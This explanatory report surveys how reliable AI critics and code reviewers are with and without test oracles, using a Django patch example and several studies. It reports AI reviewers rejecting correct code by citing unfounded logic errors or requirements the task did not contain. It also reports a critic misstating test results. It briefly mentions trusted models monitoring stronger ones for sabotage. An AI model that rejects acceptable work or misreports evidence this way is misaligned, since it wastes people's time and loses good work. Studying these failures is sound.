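# How reliable AI critics are with and without a ground-truth check

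## What critics and test oracles are

An AI critic is a model that judges a piece of work, often another model's output, and may explain what is wrong with it. In software engineering, a test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program has behaved acceptably, such as running a test suite. Their jobs overlap, and people mostly use a critic where a good oracle is missing or impractical. How far anyone can trust the critic then depends a good deal on whether some outside check supports its verdict.

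One example is a small fix to Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django programmers can filter database records with a lookup called `isnull`, which returns the records in which a given field is empty if set to True and the others if set to False. André Ericson, a contributor, had passed it other values and noticed that they worked in simple queries but failed silently in some queries that joined several tables. In the discussion under his ticket, *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, the maintainer Mariusz Felisiak first refused to support such values, then agreed that Django should raise an error for anything except True or False.

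*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the patch that an AI coding agent wrote for this ticket. The agent found the right place in the code and added a guard, a line that raises an error if the supplied value is `not in (True, False)`. It also added a test of the new behaviour. The patch reads well, but it is wrong because the guard accepts the integers 1 and 0. Python's True and False are a specialised kind of integer, as LernerPython's *2+2 might be 4, but what is True+True?* (2017) explains, and they inherit the integers' method for comparing values. Python therefore treats 1 as equal to True and 0 as equal to False. Since `in` checks for equality, `1 in (True, False)` is true, and so is `0 in (True, False)`. A test that tried only the text 'false' would pass without revealing the bug.

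Felisiak had suggested a different guard, `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`, which checks the value's type and so excludes 1 and 0. He also said that many people probably pass those numbers. Guo and colleagues ran Django's official test for the ticket on the agent's patch, and the patch failed. A reader who remembers that Python treats True and 1 as equal can find the fault by eye, but the test exposes it regardless. One critic in the study was uncertain about the patch after reading the agent's whole working record, but consistently rejected it when given the test result.

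### What a critic returns, and where people use one

A critic outputs a verdict and an explanation. The verdict is accept, reject or, in some designs, uncertain. The explanation gives the reason for the verdict and may point to the evidence. Researchers also call a critic model a judge, a reviewer or a verifier.

A critic can give the right verdict with an unhelpful explanation. Suppose it rejects the Django patch because the patch edits a test file. The verdict is right, but the explanation doesn't help the programmer who has to repair the guard. Most of the error rates defined below count only verdicts, so this rejection would fully count as a catch.

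People use critics at several stages, including training, where the critic's verdict or score serves as a reward and the model shifts towards work the critic accepts. Guo and colleagues mention prover-verifier games, a training method that pushes a model towards answers a small verifier can check. A critic that wrongly accepts some kind of flawed work during training does lasting damage, because the model learns to produce more of it.

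Critics also choose among answers when a system writes several candidate solutions and keeps the one the critic ranks highest. Only the order matters here, so a critic that scores every candidate too low by the same amount still picks the same one.

Harshness does matter when a critic reviews code before release, as in the Django example. Developers now hand whole tasks to coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor and get back a patch with a confident summary. Somebody has to decide whether the patch resolves the issue. If a critic decides, each wrong rejection wastes a person's time or loses a good patch, and each wrong acceptance puts a fault into the product. Critics are also used for monitoring, where a weaker but trusted model checks a stronger model's actions for signs of sabotage.

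### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the word "oracle" in software testing to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Howden himself, writing thirty years after that paper, says only that the term appears to come from it.

An ordinary test has three steps. The tester picks an input, works out what the program should do with it, and compares that with what the program does. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, call whatever carries out the second and third steps an oracle. Barr and colleagues count nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically, and point out that the large advances in this area don't help with deciding whether the output is right. A computer can run a program on a million inputs overnight, but without an oracle a person has to check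 the outputs.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. It is worst for the programs that Elaine Weyuker called non-testable in her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs*. A program is non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if one exists in principle but takes too much effort to use. The first group includes programs written "in order to determine the answer in the first place", such as a model that forecasts next year's harvest, which nobody can check until the harvest is in. An example of the second is an engineering calculation that a person could redo by hand, but only with four months of work.

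One of Weyuker's suggestions for testing such programs was to write a second program for the same task, perhaps simpler and slower, and compare the two. Patel and Hierons, who treat "oracle problem" and "non-testable system" as names for the same situation, later reviewed 137 studies of techniques for dealing with it. They cover five families of technique, including comparison between versions and metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's outputs relate to one another when the inputs change in a known way.

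A test oracle is less definitive than its name suggests. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on the testing teacher Cem Kaner's website, calls it a myth that any tool simply tells the tester whether the program passed. The essay adds that the Greek oracles brought disaster on people who misread them. Test results also need interpretation, whether the test passes or fails.

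### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the knowledge of correct behaviour comes from.

The largest group, 317 publications, concerns specified oracles, which rely on a written specification of what the program must do, in a form that a computer can check. The specification can be a full mathematical model, but more commonly it is an assertion, a statement inside the program that must hold whenever execution reaches it. For example, a banking program might assert that no withdrawal leaves a savings account below zero. If a withdrawal leaves a balance of minus forty pounds, either the program or the assertion is wrong.

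Specifications are rare in practice and go out of date quickly. Testers without one can use a derived oracle (245 publications), which takes its information from other artefacts, such as documentation, records of past runs or another version of the program. The most common example is the previous release. If an update to a payroll system was meant to change only the layout of the payslips, the new version should give every employee the same net pay as the old one. This assumes the old version was right. If it miscalculated overtime, a new version with the same error will pass.

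Implicit oracles (76 publications) need no knowledge of the particular program. If a word processor crashes when the user pastes a long paragraph, anyone can tell that something is wrong without consulting the manual. This is why fuzzing works, the technique of feeding a program large amounts of random input and waiting for it to crash. But an implicit oracle detects only blatant failures, so it would miss a payroll program that runs normally but pays everyone half their salary. A crash is also not always a failure, since it can be acceptable or even desirable in a system designed to find crashes.

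The remaining 56 publications cover cases with no automated oracle, where a person has to judge the output. For example, a tester might open a redesigned web page and decide whether it looks right. Some research reduces this work by cutting the number and length of the tests that a person has to read. Other research makes the test data easier to understand, because people judge realistic names and addresses faster than random strings of characters.

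The official check in the Django example combines two of these kinds. It comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, and has two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair, so they work as a small specification of the requested change. The pass-to-pass tests should pass both before and after the repair, so they are a derived oracle that uses the old version as the standard.

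A critic that reads a patch without any other information does the job of the human tester in the fourth category. Critics are most attractive in this role because human judgement is the expensive part of testing, but their mistakes are also hardest to notice here.

### Ground truth, soundness and completeness

Judging how good an oracle is requires something to compare it with. Barr and colleagues define an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer about every behaviour. They use G to state definitions, and note that nobody can know it except in trivial cases.

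A real oracle *D* takes an observed behaviour *a* (roughly, what the tester did to the program and how the program responded) and returns true if it is acceptable or false if it is unacceptable. *D* is a partial function, meaning it returns nothing for some behaviours. Two properties relate *D* to the ground truth.

- D is sound if D(a) implies G(a). Whatever the oracle accepts really is correct.
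- D is complete if G(a) implies D(a). Whatever really is correct, the oracle accepts.

It is easy to make an oracle either complete or sound. One that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is sound because it never accepts anything wrong. But Barr and colleagues note that oracles in general cannot be both.

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, had earlier given much the same definitions, with examples of how each property fails. An oracle is not complete if it rejects a correct program, for example because it expects exactly 1⅓ and the program prints 1.3334, which is accurate enough for the purpose. An oracle is not sound if it accepts a faulty run, which can happen when it checks only some of the program's outputs and the fault appears in another. They judge that testers usually design oracles to be complete, but that the oracles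 people use in practice are rarely sound. On that view, a failed test is fairly strong evidence of a fault, while a passed test is weaker evidence of correctness.

In a later paper, Howden distinguishes two kinds of partial oracle. A necessity oracle can return only "invalid" or "unknown", and a sufficiency oracle can return only "valid" or "unknown". His example is a program that merges two sorted files into one. A necessity oracle for this program checks the length of the merged file. If it differs from the sum of the two input lengths, the output is certainly wrong, but if it matches, the entries may still be in the wrong order. A sufficiency oracle returns "valid" when one input file is empty and the output equals the other. Used together, the two oracles settle more cases than either does alone, but they still return "unknown" for the rest.

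These definitions don't specify where G comes from. Staats and colleagues insist that the standard is what the software truly ought to do, which may differ from the written requirements. In the Django ticket, that standard depended on a maintainer's decision. The ticket began as a complaint that values other than True and False did not work properly in joined queries. If Felisiak, the maintainer, had decided to support such values, a patch that let 1 through could have been right. It was a defect because Felisiak decided not to support them. Experiments on critics need a label for every piece of work, so they usually use an executable oracle as the ground truth. Guo and colleagues do this openly, defining correctness as passing the official tests. The substitution is reasonable, but a critic that spots a real fault the tests miss will be scored as mistaken.

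A language model can also give different verdicts on the same work. Barr and colleagues offer a probabilistic version of their definitions for such oracles. The oracle must beat a coin flip by a real margin, and repeated sampling can then raise confidence to any desired level. Voting reduces random error, but it also reinforces a misreading that the critic makes more often than not. If a critic accepts a certain correct patch 60% of the time, a majority of five independent runs accepts it about 68% of the time. If it accepts the patch only 40% of the time, the majority accepts it about 32% of the time.

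### Error rates, and what a rejection is worth

Soundness and completeness are all-or-nothing properties, and no critic has either, so studies measure how often critics make each kind of error. The catch rate is the share of defective work that a critic rejects. The false acceptance rate, which Guo and colleagues call the miss rate, is the share of defective work that it accepts, and would be zero for a sound critic. The false rejection rate, which they call over-rejection, is the share of acceptable work that it rejects, and would be zero for a complete critic.

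None of these figures means much alone. A critic that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because if nine patches in ten are fine, a critic that accepts everything is right 90% of the time without catching any bad patches.

When a critic can abstain, or decline to give a verdict, its catch rate and false acceptance rate may no longer add up to one. If it sees 100 defective patches, rejects 70, accepts 10 and abstains on 20, its catch rate is 0.70 and its false acceptance rate is 0.10. Excluding the abstentions would raise the catch rate to 70 out of 80, or 0.875. Guo and colleagues keep abstentions in the denominator and also report coverage, the share of all cases that the critic decides, and risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong. A critic can achieve a low risk by abstaining on every difficult case, so risk and coverage need to be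 read together.

All these rates are measured on work whose quality is already known, but a person who receives a rejection wants to know how likely the work is to be defective. That likelihood depends on how common defects are.

Let π be the share of defective work, c the catch rate and r the false rejection rate. Out of N pieces of work, πN are defective, and the critic rejects πcN of them. The other (1−π)N are acceptable, and it rejects (1−π)rN of those. The share of rejections that are justified is therefore

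πc / (πc + (1−π)r).

If one piece of work in ten is defective, a critic that seems fairly good, with c = 0.9 and r = 0.2, is wrong in two thirds of its rejections. Among 1,000 pieces, it rejects 90 of the 100 defective ones and 180 of the 900 acceptable ones, so only 90 of its 270 rejections are justified.

The same critic looks quite different where defects are more or less common. The figures below assume that it never abstains.

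| Share of work that is defective | Rejections that are justified | Accepted work that is defective |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |
| 66% | 90% | 19% |

The last row matches the main set of patches in Guo and colleagues' benchmark, where 101 of 154 were defective. Benchmarks need many defects to measure a catch rate. But if nine in ten of a critic's rejections are correct on such a set, only one in three would be correct for the same critic in a project where a tenth of the patches are defective. Applying a benchmark result in practice therefore means keeping c and r but using the local value of π.

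The formula also shows that when defects are rare, reducing false rejections helps much more than catching more defects. In the example with π = 0.1, raising the catch rate from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts the share of rejections that are justified only from 33% to 36%. Halving the false rejection rate to 0.1 instead lifts it to 50%, and reaching 90% would take a false rejection rate of about 0.011.

Better coding agents make this harder. As an agent improves, π falls, and a growing share of the alarms from a critic with fixed error rates are false. The catch rate probably falls too, because the remaining faults tend to be hard to see, such as a guard that stops every wrong value except 1 and 0.

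## Critics that judge by reading alone

A critic that has only the task and the work can still trace the work step by step. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes Claude Haiku's review of a short function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Haiku traced the call on 35 and 21 to a call on 14 and 21, and found that the next call would have the same arguments, so the function would never reach an answer. It proposed moving the remainder to the second argument, and the repaired function correctly returned 7.

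The critic can also solve the problem itself and compare answers, or use what it learned in training, such as how a library behaves. Surface cues also influence it. Farrag cites Zheng and colleagues on judges' bias towards longer answers, and Moon and colleagues on code judges that respond to features irrelevant to correctness. Because the critic has no other evidence, a gap in its knowledge or a mistake in its reasoning can directly affect its verdict.

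### Solving the problem again

Suppose a critic accepts an answer only if it matches the critic's own. Let s be the probability that the critic solves the problem, and assume its mistakes are unrelated to those of the model it judges. The critic rejects a correct answer whenever its own is wrong, so its false rejection rate is 1 − s. It accepts a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. If m is the chance that two wrong answers match, the false acceptance rate is (1 − s)m. With s = 0.6 and m = 0.2, the critic rejects 40% of correct answers and accepts 8% of wrong ones.

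Real critics don't follow this rule so strictly. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and then judge the answers that three generally weaker models gave to the same questions. At first sight, judging depends heavily on solving. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89% as a judge on the questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the others. (The score is F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.)

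Much of that gap comes from how hard the questions are, though. The judges tended to accept answers, on average marking 11 to 22 percentage points more of them correct than were. This bias causes few errors on easy questions, where the other model is usually right as well, but many on hard ones. Once Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the judged answer was correct, the correlation between solving a question and judging an answer to it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset, and never above 0.5. They attributed the weak correlation mainly to the judges' sensitivity to the answer being judged. Even on MMLU Pro questions they had solved themselves, strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B were right only around 60% of the time when the other model's answer was wrong.

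Their remedy was to give each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The correlation between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to judge answers then exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. However, a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct one because the two don't match. In one of their sample problems, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and bakes 5 in a pie, which leaves 17. A judge that had worked out 11 could reject 17. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that answered more than half the questions correctly.

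### The dispute over self-correction

In self-correction, a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. Experiments on this are indirect evidence about critics, because revision helps only if the critic can tell which answers need it. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

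(1 − a)f − ab.

Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that two of the methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule the model never revises a right answer, so accuracy can't fall, and even random guessing would raise the score. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the rule but fell to 38.1% after one round of self-correction without it. The wrong options in that dataset often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards them. GPT-4 was steadier, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, still fell from 95.5% to 91.5%.

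Huang and colleagues traced another reported gain to a poor first prompt. The task was to write text that met certain constraints, and the original experiment had stated the instructions properly only at the feedback stage. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. Having copies of a model debate one another was also less accurate than taking a majority vote. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and majority voting scored 88.2%.

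*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself improves its best first answers on general tasks. The main difficulty was producing reliable criticism, since models could revise well enough when they were given it. Self-correction worked with suitable outside tools, such as a code interpreter, and after fine-tuning, which often took more than 100,000 examples.

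Kamoi and colleagues also found exceptions among tasks whose answers are easy to check. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, the model can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 out of four given numbers, checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic.

Later results were more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods on a benchmark called CorrectBench. Averaged over the models tested, Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised accuracy on the MATH dataset from 75.1% to 81.8%. Its largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. If the models saw the usual four options, the starting score is below the 25% expected from guessing, so this gain may partly reflect a weak first prompt. A version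 of Reflexion without the external tools it relies on lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 67.6%.

Tie and colleagues measured f and b directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three hard datasets. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model asks itself checking questions, fixed 40.8% of wrong answers (f) and spoiled 7.5% of right ones (b). At those rates, self-correction helps only when the accuracy of the first answers is below f/(f + b), or about 84%. Strong models often score above that on standard benchmarks, which may be one reason additional correction did little for DeepSeek-V3, a model with advanced reasoning training. Tie and colleagues suggest that such models already correct themselves while working out the first answer.

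A high starting score can't be the whole explanation. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, and the model initially scored only 34.2%. Revision changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a final score of 35.4%. Most of the initial answers were wrong, but the model was poor at telling which ones.

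Using a different model as the critic may help. *TCS-BENCH*, a 2026 benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so asking again revealed little. Critiques by a different model did much better, with an AUC of 0.854 to 0.896. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct proof gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and random guessing would give 0.5.

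### Reviewing code without running it

Code reviewers usually judge someone else's work, and early AI reviewers did poorly at it because they often rejected correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program as well. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, the longest prompt mostly made GPT-4o stricter. It rejected 73.2% of the correct solutions, up from 26.2% when it gave only a verdict, while the share of buggy solutions it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero.

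Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the models claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, they relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were comparatively rare.

The wording of the longest prompt may have contributed. The model is told to give its verdict first, then an explanation and a repair only "if your answer was NO". A model that gives its verdict immediately has read two instructions that apply only to faulty code, but hasn't yet written any explanation that could change the verdict. The effect was not universal, since asking Mistral Small for an explanation made it more lenient on HumanEval.

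Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and found far fewer false rejections. The table gives the average false rejection rates, which Farrag calculated for the original study from its published results.

| Study and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original scoring | 41.9% | 60.7% |
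| Farrag, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, audited programs | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same programs, prompts and scoring. Better models are a likely cause of the improvement, but the sampling settings and system prompt also changed between the studies. For the third row, Farrag kept only programs whose labels agreed with stronger tests, and added Java translations. For the last row, he corrected the labels after finding defects in many of the programs that were labelled correct but that reviewers had rejected. The rates in that row may be slightly too low, because he searched for defects mainly among programs that a reviewer had rejected.

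The longer prompt still made the newer models stricter. It multiplied false rejections by 1.37 to 1.51 in the replication, depending on the scoring, compared with 1.45 in the original study. But the same proportional increase matters less when the starting rate is low. With the corrected labels, if 10 of 100 programs were buggy, either prompt would catch about 9.9 of the 10. The bare-verdict prompt would wrongly reject 3.3 good programs, about a quarter of its rejections, and the longer prompt would wrongly reject 5.3, about a third.

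When the reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program under the longer prompt, 93.1% of their repairs passed the task's tests. Judge models rated 99.5% of the explanations as identifying the planted bug, though no person checked those ratings.

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When asked for only a verdict on the audited programs, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the correct ones and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Farrag tested Claude Opus 5.5 separately with the longer prompt, and it rejected 3.8% of correct code, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Haiku model. Farrag also cites a study by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, but all except one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

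These catch rates apply to short programs with known bugs. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied a harder kind of defect in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They used 90 Django patches written by coding agents, all of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the SWE-bench benchmark. Stronger tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering.

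| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

Besides reading the patches, the reviewers could run code and write their own tests, but they didn't see the official tests. They still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. Shen and colleagues estimate that a sixth of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. If incoming patches were wrong at that rate, review by Opus at high effort would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

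Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because a reviewer could follow the issue faithfully and still accept a patch that failed the tests. A model that categorised the wrong patches judged that in 32 of the 55 cases, the issue didn't require the behaviour checked by the failing test. It judged that the issue clearly required that behaviour in only 6.

Background knowledge did not help much either. Given only the text of the issues, Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes that weren't already in the issues, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. Yet it accepted 71% of wrong patches in the reviews where memory of the fix seemed decisive, compared with 46% in the others. The difficulty of the patches could explain the difference, and Claude Opus was also used to identify those reviews. Still, there is no sign that remembering a fix helped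 Opus spot wrong patches.

### Ratings without a reference answer

Much of what people ask models to judge, such as advice or an essay, has no single correct answer, so the critic gives a score instead. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models as judges on responses to 5,000 prompts. Each judge scored every response ten times, with some randomness in its output. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score for a response only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

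The judges also scored generously. Each prompt came with a preferred and a less preferred response, and some judges gave even the less preferred ones an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in 42.5%. A critic can't pick the best of several answers if it gives them all the same score. Switching to a ten-point scale reduced Llama 70B's ties to about 27%.

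Girrbach and colleagues got finer-grained scores by using the probabilities the model assigned to each possible rating. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.1, 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.3, the weighted score is 8.2, and it stays the same on every run. Such methods improved average accuracy in choosing between two responses by up to 5 percentage points, but they can't correct a judge that is confidently wrong. Many of these comparisons also measured accuracy against the preferences of another model, GPT-4.

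These judges were too lenient, whereas Jin and Chen's reviewers were too strict. That makes it hard to correct unaided verdicts with a standard adjustment, such as subtracting a point from every score. The size and even the direction of the bias have to be measured for each model, prompt and kind of work.

### Where reading is enough

Reading works best when the work is short, the critic can see the whole requirement, and each part is easy to check. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but a model can check one by going through the clauses. Stav and colleagues found that self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on SAT, averaged over five models. On SAT, it changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25%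 on the question-answering benchmarks.

They also had two models rate how checkable each task in a broad reasoning benchmark was. Self-correction tended to help more on the more checkable tasks, with a correlation of 0.65. It did little or no good on tasks such as recommending a film, which scored low on both checkability and the amount of reasoning needed.

A critic can fail on a long proof even when each step is easy to check. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a proof-checking task in which a model must confirm dozens or hundreds of small inferences without a mistake. If a critic judged each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would judge every step of a 100-step proof correctly only 37% of the time.

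Short functions with a written requirement mostly meet these conditions, and the best current models review them well enough to be useful, especially if a programmer checks each rejection. Patches to a large project often don't, because whether they are correct depends partly on how the rest of the code behaves or what the maintainers want. An unaided critic can find some of the faults that remain in patches that have passed a project's ordinary tests, but a team that relied on it as the final check would let many through.

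## Critics shown test results or reference answers

Researchers can measure how much a critic depends on an outside check by having the same model review the same work with and without it, for example patches with and without test results, and comparing its error rates. Comparing two different critics is less informative, because the one that does better with test results may simply be the better model.

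Comparing critics with and without test results or reference answers requires both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, because the added evidence can make a critic reject more work without making it better at telling good work from bad. Suppose a critic catches 40% of defective patches and wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable ones, and that extra evidence raises those figures to 80% and 50%. The catch rate doubles, but if half the patches are defective, the share of rejections that are justified falls from 80% to 62%. This share is πc / (πc + (1−π)r), where π is the fraction of patches that are defective, c is the catch rate and r is the false rejection rate. If c and r are equal, the share is π, so a rejected patch is no more likely to be defective than one picked at random.

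### Three kinds of evidence about the same patches

Guo and colleagues used this design. GPT-5.4, working as a coding agent, attempted 154 issues from ten open-source Python projects, and 101 of its submissions failed the official tests. In 76 of those, the agent had left out something the issue required, such as a branch or a check. Another 9 broke working behaviour, and the other 16 changed no code. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to spot because a patch shows only what changed.

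Six models served as critics: GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 235B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B ("B" means billion parameters). All were from an earlier or smaller class of model than the agent they reviewed. They had no tools and could only read. Each voted five times on every patch. The majority decided, and a tie counted as uncertain.

The critics saw three kinds of evidence. The first was the agent's own account, meaning its patch, its closing summary or the full record of its work. The second was organised notes that matched the changed code to the requirements and flagged possible risks and gaps, though nobody had checked whether the flags were right. The third was the result of an independently run check, in this case the official tests.

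The Django patch from the start of this report shows the difference. Llama 8B voted to accept it all five times when given only the issue and the patch, and to reject it all five times when given the notes. The notes contained a useful hint that checking membership among True and False can behave surprisingly for 0 and 1. But they also included warnings that the patch edited test files and that the agent's log contained an unresolved failure. Warnings like these appear on good patches too, and with such notes Llama 8B rejected about three quarters of the acceptable patches in the full set. When given the official result, it again rejected the Django patch unanimously, this time because a named test had failed.

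For example, the notes were misleading about a correct patch to PHP CS Fixer, a tool that tidies PHP code. They listed the patch's validation as failed, but the agent's test commands had failed because PHP's testing program was missing from its environment. They also included a warning because the patch changed a test file, though careful programmers do that when adding a feature.

### How the notes and the test results changed the verdicts

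Critics shown only the patch accepted almost everything. Llama 8B missed all nine omissions among the 32 Django patches that Guo and colleagues used to design their study, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of omissions. Almost all of the rejections were correct, though. Reading the agent's full record didn't solve the problem, since Qwen 32B caught only 17% of omissions with it. With the notes, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective patches in the design set but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones.

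A correct note can help critics catch faulty fixes. Guo and colleagues deleted one necessary piece from each of 15 official fixes, leaving code that still ran. When they added a note naming the missing piece, GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 0.53 to 1.00 and Llama 8B's from 0.07 to 1.00. An empty section in the same format produced no such gain. But in practice, the notes mix true warnings with false ones, and a critic that can't run code has little basis for telling them apart.

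For the main comparison, Guo and colleagues used the other 122 patches, of which 90 were defective and 32 acceptable. They prepared the official results in two formats, one that kept the unchecked risk warnings and one that removed them. They used the design set to choose a format for each critic and fixed that choice before the test.

| Critic | Catch rate, notes | False rejection rate, notes | Catch rate, official results | False rejection rate, official results |
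|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the columns for the notes, the two rates are nearly equal for every critic. The largest gap is 0.10, for GPT-OSS, and with only 32 acceptable patches, a gap of that size could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 made about 62 justified rejections and 20 unjustified ones, so 76% of the patches it rejected were defective. Since 74% of all the patches were defective, a patch it rejected was barely more likely to be defective than one picked at random. The critics differed mainly in how often they rejected patches, and model size didn't predict this, since the 8B model had the highest catch rate, GPT-4.1 the second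 highest, and Qwen3 235B the lowest.

When shown the official results, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS classified all 122 patches correctly. Llama 8B did nearly as well, missing about two of the 90 defective patches and rejecting none of the acceptable ones. Of the six critics, all but Qwen 72B improved on both rates.

The pattern held for other agents and languages. On 59 submissions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three critics tested with official results caught all 44 defective ones, and their only error was that Llama 8B rejected one acceptable patch. Guo and colleagues also collected 61 correct patches by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, some in languages other than Python. The three critics accepted only 12, 5 and 7 of these with the notes, but 49, 61 and 61 with the official results. Many of the failures with the notes were abstentions, including 40 by GPT-4.1, which take up a person's time but don't reject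 a good patch.

### What the perfect scores measure

Since the official tests also supplied the labels, a script that rejects on a failure and accepts on a pass would have scored 1.00 and 0.00 without looking at any code. The perfect scores therefore show that a critic can read a decisive result, but not that it judges code any better. Guo and colleagues present the condition as an upper bound, because official tests for a new issue don't exist when a real reviewer needs them. In one of the prompts they print, they give the critic the script's rule, telling it to reject if the relevant tests failed and to accept if they passed and it sees no concrete obstacle.

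By that standard, every wrong verdict is a reading error, and Qwen 72B made many. Guo and colleagues ran it again on the full set and examined 198 of its wrong rejections. In 173 of them, the stated reason contradicted the evidence it cited. In a typical case, the model wrote that the official tests had failed while quoting lines that showed they had passed. It gave weight instead to the agent's own attempts to run tests, which had failed because of the environment. Telling the model explicitly to treat the official results as decisive barely helped. When shown those results without the warnings, it rejected 41 of the 53 acceptable patches under the original instructions and 40 under the new ones.

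Llama 8B sometimes made the same mistake. It voted to reject the correct PHP patch all five times, although the evidence showed that both groups of official tests had passed. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the issue's text, which describes in detail how the tool malfunctioned before the patch. The model apparently mistook that description for a test result.

They advise letting a program act directly on a decisive result and sending the critic only the cases that no check has settled. The main difficulty is then getting enough checks, and when they replaced the official tests with generated ones, they recovered only part of the benefit. The comparison does show that the critics' rejections carried almost no information about correctness, even when the notes gave them more to read in a tidier form.

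### Test results that settle less

Farrag made a similar change but gave the critics weaker evidence, and found a much smaller effect. His six critics reviewed 1,036 short programs, of which 424 were labelled correct. They used the long prompt, which asks for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. In the extra condition, he ran each program on the examples in its task's requirement and added the results to the prompt. For each example, the prompt listed the returned value, the expected value and whether they matched.

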